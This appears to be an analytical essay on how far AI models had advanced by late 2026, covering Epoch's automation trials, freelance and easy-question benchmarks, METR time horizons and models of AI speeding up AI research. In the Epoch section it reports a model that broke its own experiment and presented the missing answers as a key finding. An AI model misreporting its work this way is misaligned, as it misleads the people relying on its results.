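Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the solutions. Roman Sauer found one of his own favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and also repeated an old saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and uses them again and again.

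Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued early in the year that AI's mathematics was fast recombination of known techniques. Sauer's example is recombination, but it solved problems that the technique's inventor had not solved with it. A lot of human mathematics is recombination of this kind, so a definition of mathematical ability that excluded Sauer's example would exclude that work too.

The results have had little practical effect so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct applications and didn't expect anyone to use the new, very slightly faster algorithm for Fourier transforms (a standard tool of signal processing) soon. But as Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse*, mathematicians who understood the ideas behind all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some of them practical.

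Mathematics also suits current models unusually well because it has features few jobs share: a proof is right or wrong, a computer can often check it, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on some of its own staff's work. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six leading models got 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

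Epoch graded the work against the requirements it would use for an employee, where 100% means that the company could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. But Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have sent the work on every task back for revision if a person had handed it in.

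Astra made one of its mistakes in a small experiment that Epoch had it run on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Someone who read only the write-up, which was presumably clear and confident, could have believed it.

Epoch published another round on 17 November, with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that once again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier, averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred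 their own output to better work by people.

None of the six models succeeded on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the models will always fail the ones that remain.

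The study is also small and covers one unusual employer. It compares models with a standard rather than with people working under the same conditions. A new employee with one attempt, no feedback and nobody to ask might also score below 100% on some of these tasks. Even so, the mistakes Hong and colleagues describe are real, and an employer would have to pay somebody to find them.

### Freelance projects

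The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, the original study used 240 projects from 23 fields, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Among the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

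In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If the index still contains 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months. Anthropic also reported scores of about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5, which were among the best models available only weeks earlier.

This is probably the most impressive trend in paid work, and it seems inconsistent with Epoch's result of zero, but the two studies apply different standards. A model passes on the Remote Labor Index if its work is as good as one professional's, and clients accept plenty of work with flaws. Epoch requires a model to meet every item on its list.

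A score of 41.3% still doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3% of freelancing, because someone has to check every project and redo the ones that fail. A client who hires Fable 5.2 for ten projects can expect about four good results. If checking costs $50 a project and a freelancer charges $200, the client pays $500 for checking and $1,200 for six replacements, plus the cost of the model. The total is at least $1,700, against $2,000 for hiring freelancers from the start. The client saves at most 15%, much less than the score suggests, and saves nothing if checking costs $80 or more a project.

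Judging finished files also leaves out some of what freelancers do, such as talking a client out of a bad idea or noticing that the brief contradicts itself.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, starting from social media posts in which people had shared models' silliest mistakes. In one published example, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

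The exam has 544 questions, made up of 136 originals and three variations on each. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if it was simple to explain, if people could solve it without special knowledge, and if it would look absurd for a capable system to fail it. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026 and later tested 18 models on the finished exam.

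On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. With several tries, they got at least one correct answer in every family of related questions. But when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations, the five models averaged 85.8%. The best scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model got right at least once and the share it got right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

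Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Additional reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, because reasoning for longer does not correct a misread image.

Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models get easy things wrong in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that people always get them right. A task counts as elementary if a majority of people can complete it, and anyone who has to count steaming mugs repeatedly may sometimes make a mistake. The models had to answer in one turn without outside tools, so a harness that let them enlarge the picture might prevent some of their mistakes.

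People used to have a similar advantage on trick questions in plain text. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday physics, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's subtitle was "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", but the team has since crossed out "Still Surpasses". With only nine people tested, the 1.8-point difference doesn't mean much, but people clearly no longer have a comfortable lead.

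### Jaggedness

A model is called jagged when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that people find no harder. One company's models solve problems that generations of mathematicians failed to solve, but also mistake faults in their own setup for discoveries. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

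People's abilities are uneven too, and many brilliant professors can't manage a calendar. But we know roughly what to expect of a person. We can assume that someone who can prove a hard theorem can also count mugs. A model's success at a hard task is poor evidence that it can do an easy one, so users have to learn its weak spots separately.

Performance is also uneven within a single activity. Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that requires long-term planning. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at the basic difficulty to winning more than 90% of games, with Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

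A model's best results show what it can do when someone can recognize success, but which tasks it can be left to do alone depends on its worst results.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a computer checks every proof. The chance of at least one correct proof in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. So a model that fails on 90% of its attempts can still be a fairly dependable source of proofs.

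Now suppose a model is right 97% of the time at each step of an office job, nobody checks its work, and one mistake spoils the result. Its chance of getting through n steps is 0.97ⁿ, which is 54% for 20 steps. It would fail nearly half of such jobs, far more than the model with a 10% success rate, which nearly always delivers.

The two cases differ in how well the work can be checked. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work matters a great deal, because a model that could reliably spot its own mistakes would turn the second case into the first. The difference in checking also explains how mathematicians and office managers can have such different impressions of the same technology in the same month.

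When judging a claim about AGI, it matters whether the speaker is thinking of AI's best results or its worst. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can make discoveries with an expert at hand, but much weaker evidence that it can do most jobs without supervision, as the words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter require.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines multiple benchmarks, to track how fast models are improving overall. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. This also lets Epoch compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

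Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November, beating Astra's previous high of 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's analysis in September put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. This one took about two, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point.

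These numbers contain some noise. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra's overall score as 166, and by late October Epoch had raised it to 169. Epoch now also calculates a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1, which is three points behind. A five-point lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

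A single overall score hides how uneven a model's abilities are because it combines them. Lee's breakdown gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the overall index but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's real work tasks. Either the work tasks require abilities that the benchmarks don't measure, or 11 tasks are too few to rank two good models.

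It is also unclear how much practical improvement a point on the index represents. From Astra to Fable 5.2, the index score rose five points and the Remote Labor Index score nearly doubled. But Mowshowitz found that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage showed on difficult, complex or long tasks. People who use chatbots only for simple tasks could therefore not notice rapid progress.

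The index can show that models are improving faster than before. But like perplexity, it has no human score to compare them with, so a rise of 14 points a year can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, by how long a human expert needs for each. It then runs a model on the tasks and calculates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon.

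Recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. These are the main figures from METR's newest results, published in a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

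A horizon of 40 hours means that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 40 hours, if those tasks were like the ones in METR's collection. The model may finish them in much less time than the expert. A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for a week.

The choice of 50% matters a great deal. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, and these two values are enough to reconstruct it approximately:

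P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.81)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and P is the chance that the model succeeds. For an eight-hour task, the formula gives GPT-5 about a 27% chance. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be one that a person could do in half a minute.

The half-minute figure may be inaccurate, since a few faulty tasks can distort the end of such a curve. But many jobs need reliability of around 99%. If today's models have a curve of the same shape, a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to about seven hours at 80% and less than nine minutes at 99%.

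The error bars are wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR's task set was close to saturation and had few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long many of those would take a person. Its November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate the human times for those too.

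*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human task times affect models' time horizons. METR's usual method treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact and ignores those who failed. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many experts fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

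The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish faster than a typical expert. The published data don't show whether it did. If so, long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR's figures show, and horizons have been growing faster than the trend suggests.

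### Turning the trend into a date

If the horizon is h now and doubles every D months, it will be h × 2^(m/D) after m months. Setting that equal to a target T and solving for m gives:

m = D × log₂(T / h)

A work month is about 167 hours, 4.2 times METR's latest time horizon of roughly 40 hours. Reaching a work month would take 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. The table also covers a work year of 2,000 hours, a stricter success rate of 80%, and the slower doubling time of seven months that held for most of the period since 2019. The 80% rows assume that the ratio between GPT-5's horizons at the two success rates still applies.

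| Target | Doublings needed | Months if doubling takes 3.6 | Months if doubling takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work month, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| A work month, 80% success | 4.5 | 16 | 32 |
| A work year, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| A work year, 80% success | 8.1 | 29 | 57 |

Counted from METR's November update, these answers range from July 2027 to the summer of 2031. Someone could correctly use METR's data to argue either that AGI is months away, by citing the top row, or that it is years away, by citing the bottom row.

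Most of the spread comes from the choice of task length and success rate, rather than from uncertainty about what models can do today. At the faster pace, if the estimate of the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, every date moves by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date for the work year by two months. Choosing a year instead of a month as the target adds 13 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds nine months, and requiring 99% would add 29.

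The choice between 3.6 and seven months also matters a lot, particularly for distant targets. It depends more on whether one expects the recent pace to last than on measurement.

None of these targets defines AGI. Few people spend a year on a single task. A manager's year consists of thousands of short tasks, many of which depend on remembering what happened months earlier. A person who answers customers' calls may never spend more than ten minutes on a task, but has to get nearly every one right. For handling those calls, a 99% horizon of nine minutes would matter more than a 50% horizon of a year. A lab that used METR's chart to support a predicted date would need to explain which task length and success rate it chose, and why.

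### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Unlike a lot of work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that testers can score. Faisal reports that models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment, and that OpenAI's own data show the same gap. Hong and colleagues similarly found that models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work such as designing an informative experiment. So a model with a horizon of a work week may still be unable to do some messy tasks that take a person an afternoon.

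This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of general ability. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because models seem to lag on messy work but are still improving at it. The best average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of jobs that clients paid for, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

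Nobody has measured the lag well. The last few requirements on Epoch's list may also be the hardest, in which case going from 82% to 100% could take much longer than going from 65% to 82%.

### When the trend has changed, it has mostly sped up

Any extrapolation can fail if the trend changes, and the trend in METR's data has changed several times, always toward faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

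Growth at the historical rate from GPT-5's horizon would have put Astra, released 13 months later, at about 8 hours. Growth at the 2025 rate would have put it at about 17 hours. METR's estimate is roughly 40 hours. That estimate comes partly from new tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the new tasks probably don't explain the whole difference.

Cotra's experience was similar. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

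People have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Commenters on tdo's post about that result pointed out that progress was well behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Forecasters who expected steady growth to speed up somewhat have been more accurate than those who expected either a slowdown or a sudden leap.

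The three past accelerations in AI progress don't guarantee another. One of the main changes of the past two years was training models to reason step by step, which labs can introduce only once. The supply of hardware is also growing more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

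That slowdown in hardware makes the faster growth in horizons more surprising, though. If more chips were the main cause of progress, the doubling time should have lengthened after 2023, but it shortened. Better methods must account for much of the difference, and how quickly researchers find them depends increasingly on how much of the research AI can do.

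## Could AI that does AI research close the gap within months?

Models that are well behind people today could still lead to AGI soon if they speed up the research that improves them. Better models would speed up that research further, so the weaknesses Epoch found might disappear faster than past trends imply. This is the strongest argument for expecting AGI or superintelligence within months, because it requires today's models to match people only at some of the work of AI research. Amodei attributed the summer's rapid progress mainly to AI helping to improve AI.

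But improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty does.

### A model of the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is AI capability, treated as a number that can double. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power.
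- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- R is research effort, which includes people, computing power and AI systems.
- λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement in the same time. It is lower if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed amount of effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, the percentage shrinks as A rises.

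Now suppose AI does the research, so that effort rises in step with capability. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without more people or chips; if λ is less than β, progress slows. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before, or about 81% as long when λ−β is 0.3. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

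| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 28 months |
| 0 | 100% | 60 months |
| −0.3 | 123% | 182 months |

Small differences in λ and β therefore change the calculated time from a little over two years to 15 years. In the top row, all the later doublings, however many there are, would fit into the first 32 months. That is physically impossible, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

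Even in the accelerating case, the first three doublings take almost 15 months, while the tenth takes about four weeks. A lab at the beginning of such a process could see only somewhat faster progress than before. Reaching AGI within months would require much stronger feedback, a faster first doubling, or a gap of only one or two doublings, and nobody knows how many doublings separate current models from AGI.

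### Is the feedback strong enough?

When progress is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has roughly tripled, which gives a ratio of 1, the borderline between accelerating and slowing down.

They then drop the assumption that research effort rises in step with capability. Using data from Epoch AI, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, which requires effort to rise by about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise at around 9% per point, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. At that rate,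 each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The test assumes a fixed number of people and chips, but labs are adding both, so the result doesn't mean that progress is about to slow. They also cite historical studies, including one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought, which found that better software doesn't sustain an acceleration unless it also adds to the research effort.

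The conclusion could easily change with different data. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, and Anson Ho's newer estimate, for the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and effort still triples, λ/β rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point. The estimated 9% exceeds that, so the process would already be self-sustaining.

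But effort may have grown more than threefold, which would bring the ratio back down. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The published figures are too uncertain to show whether the labs are above or below the threshold.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

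Those ratings may be biased, since Epoch found that models rate their own output above better work by people. But a constant bias wouldn't explain such a large increase in six months, so Claude's role has probably grown a lot even if 26% is too high.

The share of work that AI does also differs from the speed-up it produces. Suppose a project's steps must be done in order, and AI instantly does steps that used to take 26% of the time. If the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the AI's work, and larger if AI also helped with the steps that people lead.

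The amount of code is a worse guide to research speed. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and The Decoder reports that Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code. A post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examines how much this increase speeds up research. If half of a researcher's time goes to things other than coding, and every piece of code needs the same amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double output. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before, and much of it may be less valuable. One reader of the post said that AI lets his team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

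Employees' estimates of their own productivity don't settle the question either. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster staff must work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times as fast, and an estimate of about eight times under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic thought the speed-up would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, which would mean around 40 times as fast if staff were already four times as productive. So the same survey result could mean that progress is close to doubling or hardly affected.

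### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR tried to measure the progress of Anthropic's models rather than the work behind it. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

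Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. The estimate was 1.4 times the old rate when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

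Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative and said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Progress has also sped up sharply before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. People developed those methods, and the faster pace then held steady for some time. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new speed-up is in addition to the earlier one, but it could partly be another one-time gain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the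 new speed-up, and thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Crossing it requires that progress be twice as fast as before and that AI plausibly be the cause. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the results similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after it had been behind in August 2025.

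This is a serious argument for a short horizon, but it depends mostly on the assumption that each increase in speed leads to a larger one. METR has measured one increase, and the data cover too short a period to show whether a larger one will follow.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

Much of AI research consists of deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill separately from coding on eight research problems, such as choosing the text on which to train a small language model. Each attempt worked as follows:

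1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. It can't write or run the code.
2. A second model, the Coder, carries out the experiment on one Nvidia H100 processor and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.
3. The Researcher studies the report and proposes another experiment, until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.
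4. The last official solution gets a score on data that the Researcher has never seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. The experts used the same Coder and had the same limits, and they couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

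Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by taking the final score of the weaker one and checking how soon the stronger one reached it. If an expert needed 40 hours of processor time and a model reached the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123.

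The baseline on each problem is the best result from about three people, so it is weaker than "the best of 24 experts" sounds. But they were all specialists, and the AI and the humans worked under unusually similar conditions.

The models' efficiency relative to the experts doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final solutions has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models are therefore reaching good results much faster, but the best results they can reach are improving at the same rate as before. That could help a lab a lot if it is short of computing power, but less if it is short of ideas.

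Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' official solutions by originality. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and some changed a method substantially. None contained an invented component, but neither did the experts' solutions, so this result reflects what 40 hours on one processor allows more than a difference between people and models.

The experts were better at recognizing noise. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On harder versions of four problems, where models couldn't see how their work would be scored, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be due to chance, but the harder versions are closer to real research, which seldom comes with a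 scoring program.

### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives everyone the problem to work on. Researchers at a lab also have to decide which problems are worth months of work, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that.

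Models seem to do better in the middle of a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude faced difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Models can also propose sound follow-up experiments after reading a recent paper, but *rTaste* (2026) treats that as a different ability from proposing new research.

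Whole research projects combine these skills. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to produce a research paper. The agents competently reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores.

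Those papers are good evidence that the agents couldn't replace a researcher. They are weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because a lab can have people choose the hypotheses and have AI do most of the other work. The speed of the loop would then depend on how quickly people can supply good hypotheses and check the results.

### Computing power for experiments

A lab with a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for the final training of its models. If experiments take up 80% of a project's time and can't go any faster, researchers who did everything else instantly would speed up the project by only a quarter.

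The main reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If efficiency on TasteVal kept doubling every three months, a year's improvement would have the same effect as 16 times as much computing power, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate in Jaffe and Sherburn's confidence interval, a year's improvement would add more than that year's new chips.

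That reply assumes that skill at small experiments carries over to large ones. TasteVal used only one processor. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and a lab may discover this only by training the large model. Studies of how well researchers can substitute for computing power have been inconclusive.

Jaffe and Sherburn used their result to redo the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that each point on the capabilities index makes experiments about 15% more productive, just short of the required gain. The same point makes AI researchers roughly 15 to 30% more productive. The total depends on how a lab divides its research spending. With 20% for AI researchers, two cases give opposite answers:

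| Share spent on experiments | Share spent on AI researchers | Share spent on people | Gain per point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | None | 17.5% | Yes |
| One third | One third | One third | 11.7% | No |

The model assumes that better AI doesn't increase how much research a salary buys, so people contribute nothing to the gain. That assumption is too strict for today's labs, where people use AI constantly. But the calculation shows why AI doing all of the research could have very different consequences from AI doing most of it.

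### Training time

New algorithms don't help much until a lab trains a model with them, and a large training run can take months. If this meant that no doubling could take less than three months, the limit would apply from the fifth doubling on in the example with λ−β = 0.3. Each doubling from then on would take three months, so ten doublings would take 36 months instead of 28, and growth would be rapid but steady instead of explosive.

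Labs can make some improvements without training a new model from scratch. They can do more reinforcement learning on an existing model, make it cheaper to run or improve its harness. A different harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points. More efficient training also shortens each run, although labs have usually used efficiency gains to train bigger models.

Other work also has to be done in sequence, because researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument by Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

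### Temporary spurts

AI may also speed up only the easiest parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%, and eliminating it would cut the total by half. Any further savings would have to come from the other process.

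Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. AI is likely to help most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model. Some parts of the work also have a natural limit. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, nobody can improve it more than twofold.

However, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. This gives some support to predictions of a short timeline, but bottlenecks are hard to see in advance because a process that hasn't improved takes up a larger share of the total resources only after the other process has improved.

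### From better AI to effects in the world

Even if none of these limits applies and AI research accelerates sharply, AI might improve mainly at mathematics, coding and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could produce a superhuman AI researcher that is still mediocre at running an office, and OpenAI's charter would not count such a system as AGI.

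Companies also take time to change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But adoption appears to be speeding up, judging by revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Epoch AI calls the 2026 acceleration "simply astonishing" but says coding agents may have caused a temporary jump.

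Slow adoption of AI by businesses is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will change within months, but it gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence could exist by then, since a lab could build it before most companies had learned to use the previous model. Slow adoption also wouldn't prevent the kind of cyberattack Amodei warned about.

### Telling a feedback loop from faster coding

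Most of the figures that labs publish would rise whether AI were improving itself or just writing code faster. Other measurements would separate the two:

| Measurement | If AI mainly speeds up coding | If a feedback loop is working |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Rises | Rises |
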